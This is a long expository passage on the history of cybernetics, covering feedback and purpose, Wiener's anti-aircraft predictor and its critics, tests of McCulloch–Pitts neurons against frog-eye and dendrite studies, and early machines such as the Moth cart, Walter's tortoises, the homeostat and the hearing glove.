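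"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in machines and living things, and that no quality unique to either had appeared "so far". Narrower classes differ, since no machine of the time could write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary and no known animal rolls on wheels. Their internal workings differ even more. Machines get their capacity mostly from speed, and organisms from large numbers of parts. A television receiver of the time worked like an eye with a single cone that scanned the picture at about 20 million steps per second, whereas a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods. The paper therefore puts a torpedo and a person in the same class based on their behaviour, without claiming that they work in the same way.

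"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not rely entirely on observable inputs and outputs, however. To show that purpose is real, Rosenblueth and colleagues appealed to our awareness of voluntary action. When we lift a glass of water, we choose the goal and the muscle movements follow automatically. They thought physiologists had failed to explain voluntary movement by stimulating the brain's motor regions because the current triggered movement without triggering a purpose. That may be right, but nobody could learn it from inputs and outputs alone.

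### When correction makes the error worse

Having feedback does not guarantee reaching the goal. Suppose that a machine is 10 units from its target, and at each step makes a correction equal to a fraction g of the current error. Engineers call g the gain. The next error is then

next error = (1 − g) × current error.

The results depend heavily on g:

| Step | g = 0.5 | g = 1.5 | g = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
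| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | −5 | −12 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −17.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 20.7 |

With a gain of 0.5, the machine approaches the target from one side. With a gain of 1.5, it overshoots each time, but by less and less, and settles just as quickly. With a gain of 2.2, every correction leaves a larger error than before. The error shrinks only if the gain is between 0 and 2. At exactly 2, the machine swings between 10 and −10 forever.

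Delay makes this worse. Suppose the signal takes time to arrive, so each correction responds to the error one step earlier. If the error has stood at 10 for two steps, a gain of 1.5 now gives errors of 10, 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, 36.25. The same gain settled without the delay, but now it produces growing swings, and the safe limit for the gain falls from 2 to 1. A correction that arrives late enough pushes the machine the way it is already going. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this as feedback that becomes positive at certain frequencies. Their example, a machine steering towards a moving light, fails in the same way as Wiener's overcorrected gun.

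They compared this with the movements of patients who have a disease of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. These patients show no obvious disturbance at rest, but when one of them lifts a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. Neurologists call this *intention tremor*. The last column of the table shows much the same pattern, and the rule may also explain why the hand is steady at rest, since an error of zero calls for no correction. Rosenblueth and colleagues inferred that the main job of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

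They presented this as a suggestion based on the likeness and gave no measurements of a patient's hand. Corrections produce growing swings whether they are too strong or too late, so no one can tell from the tremor alone which fault the disease causes. Still, the theory connected a symptom to a kind of mechanism that physiologists could look for, and a light-seeking cart later showed the same tremor.

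### The anti-aircraft predictor

Wiener and Bigelow had meanwhile spent two years on a harder form of the cat's problem, aiming heavy anti-aircraft guns whose shells took about 20 seconds to arrive. In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, Wiener (1942) explained to the government's fire-control committee that aiming is difficult even when the pilot tries to fly straight, because air currents push the plane about and the people and instruments tracking it make errors.

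The simplest forecast takes two positions and extends the line between them. If the readings are 10 seconds apart, it comes to

position in 20 seconds = 3 × position now − 2 × position 10 seconds ago.

A plane that has gone from 0 to 1,000 yards in that time should therefore reach 3,000. If the latest reading is wrong by 10 yards, the forecast is wrong by 30. With readings only one second apart, the same error would make the forecast wrong by 210 yards. Using older readings reduces the effect of tracking errors, but makes the forecast less accurate if the plane has turned since. Wiener met this trade-off early on, when he tested his first design on Vannevar Bush's differential analyser, a mechanical computer. The better the design predicted on straight stretches, the more wildly it overshot when the course changed.

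His solution was to let the statistics of past flight set the compromise. The new method used the 11 most recent positions, at one-second intervals, and gave each a weight:

position in 20 seconds = w₀X₀ + w₁X₁ + … + w₁₀X₁₀,

where X₀ is the present position and X₁₀ the position 10 seconds ago. The two-point formula is a special case, with weights of 3 and −2 at the ends and zeros in between. To choose the weights, Wiener calculated *autocorrelations*, which are averages of the product of two values a fixed time apart and show how far the past is a guide to the future. He then solved for the weights that make the mean of the squared errors as small as possible. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had worked out an essentially similar method somewhat earlier, as Wiener acknowledged.

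Wiener knew that squared error was the wrong quantity to minimize. The army wanted hits, and he counted a burst within 40 yards as a hit. Suppose one method misses by 10 yards and then by 500, while another misses by 60 yards both times. The second has a far smaller mean squared error, but only the first scores a hit. Wiener used squared error anyway because he couldn't find a way to treat hits mathematically.

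The calculation involved human behavior both in flying the plane and in tracking it. Bigelow built a laboratory rig in which a guide light moved across a wall and an operator tried to follow it with a second light. The control was deliberately awkward. It set the second light's speed instead of its position, and its feel misled the operator's hand. A circuit tuned on earlier runs then predicted the resulting track with what Wiener called "very significant" success. In the real flight data, Wiener found a gap in the frequencies at a period of about 13.5 seconds. He attributed the slower movements mainly to the plane and the faster ones mainly to the trackers' errors.

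The historian of science Peter Galison describes the reasoning in an interview, *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003). For aiming, it made no difference whether a plane rocked because of its design, its pilot or the wind, so Wiener treated pilot and plane as one machine. The gunner also had measurable delays and became another part of the same system. Galison adds that officials who saw the device found its forecasts uncanny, but that it never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead.

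Wiener tested the method on recordings of two flights, numbers 303 and 304, from the Antiaircraft Artillery Board at Camp Davis in North Carolina. The main competitor was the two-point formula. In January 1943 he added a version by the engineer Hendrik Bode, which extends the line from a fixed point at the start of the course. These are the hits each method would have scored:

| Report and course | Fixed starting point | Point 10 seconds back | Wiener's statistical method |
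|---|---|---|---|
| December 1942, course 303 | not reported | 41 | 43 |
| December 1942, course 304 | not reported | 53 | 48 |
| January 1943, course 303 | 6 | 22 | 23 |
| January 1943, course 304 | 35 | 55 | 49 |

In December, the weights for both courses came from the data for 303. On that course, Wiener's forecast was closer than the two-point formula's 90 times out of 134, but this produced only two more hits. On 304, which the method had not seen before, the simple formula won. For January he combined the data from both courses and used statistics only to correct Bode's method for sideways error, with much the same outcome. (He did not explain why the two-point formula's hits on course 303 fell from 41 to 22 between the reports.)

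Wiener himself concluded that the improvement on 303 was "scarcely enough to justify" new apparatus and that work on long-range predictors had reached the point of diminishing returns. He recommended concentrating on faster production and simplicity of use. He thought the main problem, whatever mathematics was used, was that a plane has a good chance of changing its path in 20 seconds. Two flights were also too few to design a predictor on, and he estimated that a proper study would need dozens and probably hundreds. The committee still thought the theory would find other applications.

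The tests provide little evidence on whether purpose is feedback, because a theory can describe how people steer without predicting where they will go. They do count against the idea that the machine had captured the pilot's intentions, since at the range that mattered it did no better than extending the plane's path in a straight line.

### Taylor and the crooked roulette wheel

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that the 1943 definitions covered almost anything. He noted that a motionless object would count as "behaving" if the things around it moved. He mainly criticised the definition of purposeful behaviour as anything that one may interpret as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. Galison lists some of his counterexamples: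 a clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve, a brick that falls off a building and kills a passer-by, and a roulette wheel with a lead weight added to its rim. The 1943 paper had used an ordinary roulette wheel as an example of a purposeless machine.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science* (1950) with *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor objected to nearly everything they had written. According to Galison, they accepted that the crooked wheel was purposeful, but distinguished it from a guided missile because the wheel is passive and the missile active. They also insisted that humans are no different from machines as objects of scientific study.

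This answer conceded more than necessary. In the 1943 classification only active behaviour could be purposeful, so calling a passive wheel purposeful made the definition even wider. The narrower idea of feedback is a better reply to the examples of the clock and the brick. A homing torpedo turns when its target turns, but the brick does not follow the passer-by who steps aside. An observer can check this without looking inside the object or asking what anyone had in mind.

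A person searching for a key that has fallen down a drain is a harder case for the feedback definition. The search has a purpose, and the person constantly corrects it by crossing off one room after another, but no signals come from the key. A defender of the theory can say that the person compares each room with a remembered key, and that this comparison provides the error. That seems plausible, and it is roughly how a thermostat works, since its target temperature exists only as a setting. But the goal is then something inside the searcher, which the method of inputs and outputs was supposed to do without.

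Extending the theory from steering to the rest of the mind was a bigger step. Galison reports that in November 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring gave Wiener a list of 14 psychological properties to reduce to circuits and outward measurements, and later added others such as generalisation and abstraction. A definition of purpose that works for torpedoes does not guarantee that properties like these can be reduced in the same way.

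### Goals without needs

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of biology, attacked the theory on different grounds in the early 1950s. *Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs, 2022) reconstructs his argument. Jonas could grant that an animal and a guided missile have the same loops of cause and effect. But an animal acts because it needs something, and the description of a feedback loop leaves that need out. The animal has to keep taking in material from its surroundings to go on existing, so its success or failure matters to it.

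Jonas asked his readers to imagine a human pilot steering a torpedo. The purpose belongs to the pilot, and the torpedo is a tool. If an automatic regulator replaces the pilot, the regulator is just another part and has no purpose of its own. The torpedo still serves the purpose of whoever launched it, and Jonas saw no reason why the change should give the torpedo as a whole a purpose.

The obvious reply to Jonas is to build a machine with something like needs. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes a theory in which a machine has to keep certain "essential variables" within a desired range. When one leaves that range, the machine varies its other settings at random until the essential variable recovers. This resembles an animal regulating its temperature. But if the designer picks the range, Jonas can again ask whose purpose this is.

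Sachs accepts that cybernetics failed to explain need, but thinks a different kind of loop can explain it. In recent theoretical biology, a living thing is a system whose parts maintain one another while energy and matter flow through it. In a cell, for example, the membrane holds in the chemicals that rebuild the membrane. If this activity stops, the living thing ceases to exist, so it has a stake in the outcome. The torpedo's steering does not maintain the torpedo, which is destroyed when it hits its target.

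Jonas would not have accepted this as a complete account. He thought we can recognise life only because we are alive ourselves, and that an observer who knew only physics would see matter passing through but no organisms. Sachs replies that biologists can identify self-maintenance without relying on their own experience of being alive. If Sachs is right, the 1943 definition is missing a condition about how a system is organised. That condition would exclude torpedoes and thermostats. It is less clear whether it would exclude every possible machine, because one that had to keep rebuilding itself might meet it.

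### The enemy in the sky

Galison is more interested in where the theory's picture of people came from than in whether the theory is true. He contrasts the calculating enemy pilot with two other wartime images, the subhuman enemy of racist propaganda and the anonymous residents of a city far below a bomber. Wiener's gunners could only watch what the plane did, since they could not question the pilot or see his face. By Galison's account, Wiener treated this limitation as an advantage, described the Allied gunner in the same way, and then extended the description to human intention in general. In a passage of his 1994 article preserved on the annotation site Hypothesis, Galison writes that "the cybernetic Enemy Other becomes the basis on which we understand ourselves".

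Galison warns that people who borrow cybernetic ideas may also adopt military habits of thought. He does not say that the war made the theory inevitable, and he points out that Bateson used feedback to study society without wanting to kill anyone.

Other historians give more credit to physiology and peacetime engineering. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, agrees that the 1943 paper grew out of the predictor, but he sees Rosenblueth's influence in how it erased the difference between machines, animals and humans. He also notes that engineers had long used negative feedback in steam-engine governors and thermostats. Guzik Glantz (2014), in *Analogías entre hombre y máquina*, argues that the central ideas of cybernetics matured in a philosophy of science club that Rosenblueth led. Rosenblueth was the chief collaborator of the physiologist Walter Cannon, who studied how the body keeps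 its internal conditions steady. An early account, *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, presents the 1943 paper as a continuation of Cannon's work.

Wiener's own reports best fit a mixed origin. In them he traced the project to questions about servomechanism design in the autumn of 1940, so feedback was there from the start. The enemy pilot is also less important in these reports than in Galison's account. Wiener told the committee that a plane taking deliberate evasive action at 10,000 feet or more curves too sharply during the shell's flight for any useful forecast. He hoped instead to predict the drift and wobble of a pilot trying to fly straight.

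## What experiments on nerve cells showed

At first, few physiologists took an interest in whether real nerve cells behave like McCulloch and Pitts's switches. Piccinini suggests that neurophysiologists largely ignored the theory because it made no testable predictions and explained nothing anyone had observed in a nerve. He quotes Lettvin's complaint that the whole field "ignored the structure, the message, and the form" of the theory, while the people it inspired went into artificial intelligence. McCulloch and Pitts did not use the theory directly in their own later experiments, and many mathematically minded neuroscientists went back to the continuous equations of Rashevsky's group.

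The theory was also hard to refute as a whole, because failing to find one net for a given ability did not rule out the equivalent nets. The assumptions about single cells were easier to test, and later work bears on most of them.

### The frog's eye

McCulloch and Pitts took part in one of the best-known of these experiments. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, recorded the signals that travel along a frog's optic nerve. Earlier physiologists had shone small spots of light on the retina and found fibres that responded when the light came on, when it went off, or both. Lettvin and his colleagues thought spots were a poor stimulus for a frog, which will starve among motionless food but leap at anything insect-sized that moves, so they decided to show it things it might eat or flee from.

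They opened a small flap of bone, laid the frog on a cork platform and covered it with a moist cloth to keep it still. They then placed a fine metal electrode among the fibres of the nerve or at their endings in the brain. An aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across surrounded the eye, and they moved small objects around inside it by sliding a large magnet over the outside.

Nearly all the fibres fell into four groups. The widths below are angles as seen from the eye (the full moon is about half a degree across):

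| Fibre | What makes it fire | Width of the area it covers | Speed of its pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast detector | A sharp edge, moving or still | About 2° | 0.2–0.5 m/s |
| Convexity detector | A small dark object with a curved edge | About 7° in one example | 0.2–0.5 m/s |
| Moving-edge detector | Any visible edge, but only while it moves | About 12° | About 2 m/s |
| Dimming detector | A fall in brightness | About 15° | About 10 m/s |

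The convexity detectors impressed the researchers most, and they admitted being tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". When they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, a fibre of this kind did not fire. It fired vigorously when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. If the object stopped inside the fibre's area, the fibre kept firing, but a tenth of a second of darkness ended the response for good.

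In the brain, the four groups of fibres end in four separate layers. Each layer forms a map of the retina, and the maps line up, so an electrode pushed straight down records signals from all four groups about the same part of the scene. Lettvin and colleagues also cut the optic nerve in a few frogs. About three months later, the fibres had grown back to roughly the right places and in the right layers. This gives some support to the idea that the wiring follows a fixed plan, at least in the frog's visual system.

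The results fit less well with the idea that the brain receives a plain copy of the image and does all the logic itself. In 1947 Pitts and McCulloch had proposed that the brain recognises shapes by transforming the image, for example by changing its size. The frog paper called such processing unlikely in the frog, because the eye has already sorted the image before it reaches the brain. It added that the 1947 theory dealt with a kind of shape recognition that frogs do not have.

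None of this contradicts the 1943 theorems. A frog's retina has between 2.5 and 3.5 million connecting neurons between the light receptors and the cells that feed the optic nerve, which leaves plenty of room for a logical net inside the eye. The firing is harder to reconcile with McCulloch and Pitts's treatment of each pulse as a statement that is either true or false. A convexity detector fires more when the object's edge is more sharply curved, and Lettvin and colleagues concluded that each fibre measures *how much* of some quality is present. If the message is in how fast and how long a fibre fires, no single pulse carries it.

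The speeds in the table also count against the assumption that only synaptic delay matters. McCulloch and Pitts had defended it by arguing that slow fibres are usually short, but in the optic nerve slow and fast fibres run the same distance. A pulse takes 1 millisecond to travel a centimetre in the fastest group and 20 to 50 milliseconds in the slowest. If each time step is one synaptic delay of half a millisecond, two pulses that start together would arrive about 40 to 100 steps apart.

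According to Lettvin, the frog experiment badly disappointed Pitts because it suggested that logic mattered much less in the brain than he had hoped. Lettvin was a friend of Pitts and was there, but he gave this account decades later, and his memory was not always reliable. Piccinini points out that Lettvin denied McCulloch and Pitts knew of Turing's work in 1943, although their paper mentions Turing machines by name. There is little from Pitts to check the story against. Kay (2001), in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, writes that Pitts destroyed much of his work in the late 1950s. Disappointment could explain this, but there could also be other causes.

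### Logic inside a single cell

Most of a neuron's synapses are on its dendrites, the branches that collect its inputs. In the 1943 model, dendrites only deliver inputs to be counted, and computing exclusive-or takes three cells. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found evidence that a single human dendrite might be able to compute it.

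Researchers worked with slices of living cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. They placed one electrode on a neuron's cell body and another on a dendrite. When they injected current into the dendrite, they found electrical spikes that depend on calcium. These spikes are largest when the current is just strong enough to trigger them, and they shrink as the current gets stronger. In one cell, dendritic currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes made the cell body fire, but weaker and stronger currents did not.

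For currents at or above the threshold, Gidon and colleagues fitted a curve of roughly this form to the spikes of 12 dendrites:

spike size = largest size × e^(−(current ÷ threshold − 1) ÷ 0.39).

If inputs X and Y each deliver exactly the threshold current, either one alone produces a full-sized spike. If their currents add, both together deliver twice the threshold, and the spike shrinks to e^(−1/0.39), or about 8 per cent of full size. The dendrite therefore responds strongly to X or Y alone but hardly at all to both, which is the exclusive-or function.

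Gidon and colleagues recorded the shrinking spikes in real cells but showed the exclusive-or only in a computer model, with 25 excitatory synapses for each input. In the same model, adding inhibitory synapses while both inputs were active brought the spike back by reducing the excess excitation, whereas under the 1943 rules inhibition can never help the cell it acts on to fire.

These results supported the all-or-none law better than the other assumptions. Pulses in the cell body stayed the same size however strong the current was, and only the dendritic spikes varied in size with the current. The dendritic spikes set off pulses in the cell body in 17 of 37 cells. In the other 20, they stayed in the dendrite and didn't affect the cell's output.

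In *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, Fişek and Häusser (2020) accepted that such a dendrite could compute exclusive-or "in principle". They warned that human samples are rare and hard to compare because patients differ in age, illness and drug history. Gidon and colleagues had partly addressed this by finding the same spikes in four cells from tumour patients, taken from different areas of the cortex than the epilepsy samples.

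In *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, published in November 2026, Li, Sun and Zang modelled three human neurons to test whether a whole cell could compute exclusive-or. They gave every synapse its own random sequence of pulses. The cell body fired when either input was active alone, but both together held the cell at a voltage too high for it to fire. This worked in at least 18 of 20 runs under each condition they repeated, but failed completely when all the synapses were active at the same instant. A McCulloch–Pitts net, by contrast, requires its cells to keep in step.

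The simulation is weaker evidence than the recordings. Li and colleagues took their formula for the dendritic spike from Gidon's model, so they tested the consequences of such spikes, not whether the formula is right. They say the effect still needs to be tested in living neurons.

### How big a network does it take to imitate one neuron?

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by training artificial networks to copy it. They started with a very simple model neuron, a close relative of the 1943 McCulloch–Pitts neuron. It adds up its inputs, whose effects fade over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A single artificial unit was enough to copy it.

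Then they used a network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a detailed simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex would fire. The version that worked had seven layers of 128 units. Given one random millisecond when the cell fired and one when it did not, the network gave the first a higher probability of firing 99.1 per cent of the time. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass more current when nearby synapses are active too. With these receptors removed from the simulation, one layer of 128 units was enough. The final journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

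These figures have led to the claim that one brain cell is equivalent to hundreds of artificial ones. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, an article from the researchers' own institute in Jerusalem, puts the number at 600 to 900. But Beniaguev and colleagues called their result an upper bound, because their training might have missed a smaller network that could do the same job. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, their networks' accuracy had nearly levelled off at four layers.

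Much smaller networks turned up soon afterwards. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, used the same simulated cell and the same standard of accuracy, and counted the adjustable numbers, or parameters, each type of network needed:

| Type of network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| The original layered network | About 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
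| Their own model, with slowly fading memories | 53,000 |
| The same, but first adding up neighbouring synapses as a branch would | 8,000 |

The last network is more than a thousand times smaller than the first, though both model the same neuron. The original network has no memory and must process a stretch of past input again at every step, while the smaller ones keep a summary of it. The size of the network therefore depends heavily on how well its design suits the cell, so the figure of 900 units per neuron is not a property of neurons themselves. Even so, a simple switch was not enough to model the cell. Spieler and colleagues' model needed between 10 and 20 separate memories to make accurate predictions, and it did much worse when it could only add its inputs.

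All of these networks copied a simulation, so any mistake in the simulated rat cell carries over to them. The method is probably better for comparing cells than for scoring any one of them. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) report in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* that networks of the same depth copied a simulated human neuron less accurately than a rat one.

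Complicated neurons may also be useful, not just an accident of biology. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) describes networks of units like Spieler's that were tested on adding spoken digits and predicting text. With a fixed total number of parameters, the best networks balanced the number of units against the complexity of each. This is an engineering result, and it doesn't account for other constraints on brains, such as energy.

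### What a wiring map leaves out

McCulloch and Pitts thought that a full description of the network of nerve cells would give psychologists everything they could hope for. Researchers can now map the full network in small pieces of brain by slicing the tissue very thinly and tracing every fibre under an electron microscope. Shapira and colleagues cite such maps among the evidence that human cortex has a larger share of interneurons, the mostly inhibitory cells that act on their neighbours.

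In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with roughly half a billion synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. Both the map and the recordings are needed to check whether cells that respond to similar things tend to connect to each other.

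But even a perfect map would not fully describe a McCulloch–Pitts net, because it would show which cells connect but not their thresholds. A description of a real neuron would have to include much more. For example, two neurons could have the same synapses from X and Y in the same places but differ in that only one produces the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues found. That neuron might respond to X or Y but not both, and the other to either or both. Their wiring diagrams would be identical, so researchers would have to record from the neurons or find out which channels their membranes contain to tell them apart.

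### Do brains still compute?

Real neurons are more complex than the simple switches in McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 model. The position and timing of their inputs matter, inhibition does not always prevent firing, and considerable processing takes place in the dendrites before the cell fires. Recordings establish some of this directly, and simulations suggest the rest.

Brains could still compute even if a single real neuron can do exclusive-or. A net of several McCulloch–Pitts cells can do it too, so the neuron may be equivalent to a small net. Many researchers have concluded that it is. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?*, a review of the field, calls dendrites "computational devices in their own right". Piccinini notes that neuroscientists still describe neurons, and even synapses, as computing, although their models seldom use logic or the theory of computation. He doubts that they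 have justified this description.

The imitation experiments also do not justify calling a process in the brain a computation in any interesting sense. A trained network can forecast the weather, but that does not show that clouds compute. To justify the term, one would want to show that the process's signals stand for something and that the animal uses them.

The frog comes closer to meeting this condition. Its convexity detectors pick out small, dark, moving things, like the frog's prey, in bright or dim light and against a busy background. But the frogs in the experiment lay still under a wet cloth, so the recordings could not show that a hunting frog relies on these fibres. The same gap remains for human dendrites. Matthew Larkum, who worked with Gidon, said in a report by ECN Berlin that nobody yet knows how these dendrites behave while the rest of the brain is working. To fill this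 gap, experimenters would have to alter such a signal in an awake, moving animal and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

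## Machines built to imitate or repair the nervous system

A signal is easier to alter inside a machine than inside a living animal. Around 1950, Wiener's colleagues at MIT turned up the feedback in a small cart until the cart failed, and Wiener compared the failures with the tremors of neurological patients. The group also worked on devices to replace a lost sense. These must meet a higher standard than imitations, because a person has to be able to use them.

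### The Moth and the Bedbug

Wiener and the engineer Jerome Wiesner proposed the cart, and Henry Singleton built it. According to Wiener in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, it had three wheels, a motor on the rear axle and a tiller that steered the front wheel. Two photocells faced forwards, one covering the left side and the other the right, and the difference between their signals controlled the steering. Wiener called the cart the Moth when it was set to turn towards the brighter side and the Bedbug when it was set to turn away.

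The cart had two feedback loops. The first ran from the light through the photocells to the steering, which changed the cart's direction and so changed what the photocells received. The second was inside the steering itself. One motor set the position the tiller should take, another moved the tiller, and the gap between the two positions drove the second motor. Each loop had its own amplifier, so the builders could overload one at a time:

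| | First loop too strong | Second loop too strong |
|---|---|---|
| What shakes | The cart's whole course, in growing swings | The tiller |
| When | While the cart steers by a light | When there is no light |
| Human counterpart | Intention tremor | Parkinson's disease |

People with Parkinson's disease often shake at rest and become steadier when they act. Wiener wrote that someone in the early stages can even be a successful eye surgeon. He proposed that moving one joint requires the body to hold others in mild tension, which takes a second, "postural" kind of feedback. Voluntary movement weakens this feedback. If the postural feedback is only slightly too strong, the movement may bring it below the level at which it starts to oscillate and cause shaking.

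The US Army Medical Corps photographed the Moth to compare it with photographs of patients, and used the comparison to teach army neurologists. The Moth was a good teaching aid because it showed how the same kind of fault in different places produced two tremors with opposite patterns.

The cart was weaker as evidence about patients. Wiener and his colleagues already knew both tremors, and they designed the cart to demonstrate a theory they had already worked out. It proved that excessive feedback is enough to produce both patterns, but a patient's tremor could have another cause. In 1960 Herbert Ehringer and Oleh Hornykiewicz reported that the brains of people who had died with Parkinson's disease contained too little dopamine, a chemical messenger. That shortage might still cause harm by unbalancing a feedback loop, but nobody could have discovered it from a cart, and the drug treatment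 that followed came from the chemical finding.

### Tortoises and the homeostat

The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter wrote to Wiener from Bristol about a similar machine whose purpose could vary. He built the first two of his "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, around 1948, and six more followed for the Festival of Britain in 1951, according to a note introducing Walter's *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (1953). Elsie had one phototube for an eye and two vacuum-tube amplifiers that controlled the steering and drive motors. Carnegie Mellon's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* describes how the tortoises moved about near a lighted hutch until their batteries ran low, then went in to recharge. The Moth kept seeking light until someone changed its setting, whereas the tortoise's response to light depended on how much charge its battery had.

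One of Walter's robot tortoises flickered and jigged in front of a mirror. In 1950 he wrote that such behaviour in an animal "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness", in a passage quoted in Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics*. He later maintained that the tortoise danced this way always and only when it was responding to its own reflection. There is some doubt about how it moved, because according to *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, the drawing Walter published looks nothing like the actual machine's regular approach and retreat.

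The circuit explains the flickering without self-awareness. Each tortoise carried a lamp that went out when its eye detected a light. In front of a mirror, the eye detected the lamp's reflection, and the lamp went out. This removed the reflection, so the lamp came back on. A second lamp on a stand, wired to switch on and off with the tortoise's own, should cause the same flickering without a mirror.

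Wiener made a similar observation about groups of tortoises, which reacted to one another's lamps. He thought most animal psychologists would call the resulting clusters social behaviour if they saw them in living animals. This can be taken as praise for the machines, but it is at least as much a warning to animal psychologists that behaviour a phototube and a lamp can produce doesn't, on its own, show that an animal has anything more.

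W. Ross Ashby's *homeostat*, from 1948, imitated adaptation instead of movement. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes four linked units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position controlled the current it sent to the others. These positions were the machine's essential variables, and each unit had 25 randomly chosen settings to try when its magnet swung too far. Ashby could reverse one of the connections, and the machine would search until it found settings that worked with the new wiring. The Moth and the tortoise could not recover from a change like that, since a Moth with its photocells swapped would become a Bedbug.

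The homeostat showed that a machine can adapt to a fault its designer never specified. It also showed how little random search can do alone. Suppose a larger machine has 20 two-way switches and works only if all of them are set correctly. It will need about a million attempts on average if it resets every switch at random each time, but only about six if it can tell which switches are correct and leave them alone. An animal with many things to regulate at once could hardly rely on the first method, so the homeostat probably becomes less like a brain as the number of variables grows.

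### The hearing glove

Wiener hoped to help deaf people follow speech through their fingers. The device, nicknamed Felix, split the sound from a microphone into five frequency bands, one for each finger of one hand, and the strength of each band controlled the strength of a vibrator under that finger. According to Witcher and Washington's *Sensory Replacement* (1956), engineers at MIT had chosen the bands so that each carried roughly the same energy over a stretch of ordinary speech.

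*On Disability and Cybernetics* (Mills, 2011) shows that Wiener neither invented nor built the device people called "Wiener's hearing glove". The user's fingers rested on vibrators, so it was not actually a glove. The psychologist Robert Gault had obtained a five-finger device from Bell Telephone Laboratories by about 1928, and Homer Dudley of Bell proposed a version much like MIT's in a 1937 patent. Wiesner brought the idea to MIT, where a graduate student, Leon Levine, did most of the detailed work.

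Wiener's contribution was mainly to explain why conveying speech through the skin might work. Skin takes in less information per second than the ear, so passing on the whole sound would be useless. But Dudley's *vocoder*, a machine for compressing telephone calls, had shown that speech remains recognisable when reduced to the changing strength of five frequency bands. Wiener estimated that this cuts the possible information to between a tenth and a hundredth of the original.

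In normal hearing, the nervous system does this selecting after the sound arrives. The glove did some of it beforehand, and Wiener described this as transferring part of the cortex's work to "an artificial external cortex". The phrase somewhat overstates what the glove did. As Mills points out, its filters imitated the inner ear, which also separates sound into frequencies. The wearer still had to learn the harder job of connecting the patterns with words, which Wiener compared to learning to drive a car.

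The best result Wiener reported was six errors in eighty trials with twelve simple words the subject had learned. The subject got 74 right, or 92.5 per cent, whereas guessing would get about seven right, so the subject was obviously feeling real differences between the words. If the eighty trials were a fair sample, the true success rate would be between about 85 and 97 per cent, but Wiener had picked out the best run, so the usual rate was probably lower.

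The small vocabulary matters more than the small number of trials. In Wiener's units of information, choosing among twelve equally likely words takes about 3.6 units, but choosing among 4,096 takes 12. According to Mills, Levine concluded in a 1949 thesis that the device was "inadequate" for conveying speech. In 1950 the team admitted that they could not tell whether changes in a subject's score between tests came from the person or the equipment. They added pens to record the pattern sent to the skin for each word, according to *Communication Research* by Arguimbau, Granlund and colleagues.

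Tests of a ten-finger device in Stockholm in about 1961 show the difficulty more clearly. In *Tests of Tactual Speech Transmission*, Pickett had two people tell pairs of sounds apart by touch while noise in their headphones masked any sound. They distinguished *s* from *t* almost every time, but *p* from *b* only 61 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They also did better with repeated copies of one recording than with sounds spoken afresh each time, which vary as they do in conversation. For the vowels in "hat" and "father", this variation cut their score from 82 per cent to 68.

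Helen Keller, the deaf-blind writer, tried the MIT device for about an hour in March 1950. Mills writes that she could not make out words but recognised the tone and tempo of some vibrations. She already read Braille and conversed by having people spell into her hand.

People can take in language quickly by touch if the code is suited to it. Mills quotes Thomas Edison, who was hard of hearing, as saying he could read Morse code by touch at 35 words per minute, or 100 with press abbreviations. But Morse requires the other person to learn the code too. The glove appealed because hearing people could go on talking as usual. Mills objects that it left the effort to deaf people and that its designers passed over sign language.

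The glove also let deaf speakers feel their own voices and compare them with other people's, a use that depended less on recognising words. Wiener likened a deaf speaker to someone using a telephone that returns none of their own voice to their ear. People on such a line shout because they can't tell how much of their voice is getting through. In *Science* in 1949, the MIT team reported that the glove immediately improved the speech of Leo Sablosky, a local deaf-blind man, but he practised with it for only a day, which is too little to show a lasting benefit.

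The project ended in 1951. Witcher and Washington attributed this to the pressure of other work, while Mills cites a biography of Wiener that describes a falling-out between Wiener, Wiesner and others in the laboratory. Splitting sound into bands later succeeded in cochlear implants, which instead deliver the result to the hearing nerve through electrodes in the inner ear. About a million people had received one by 2022.

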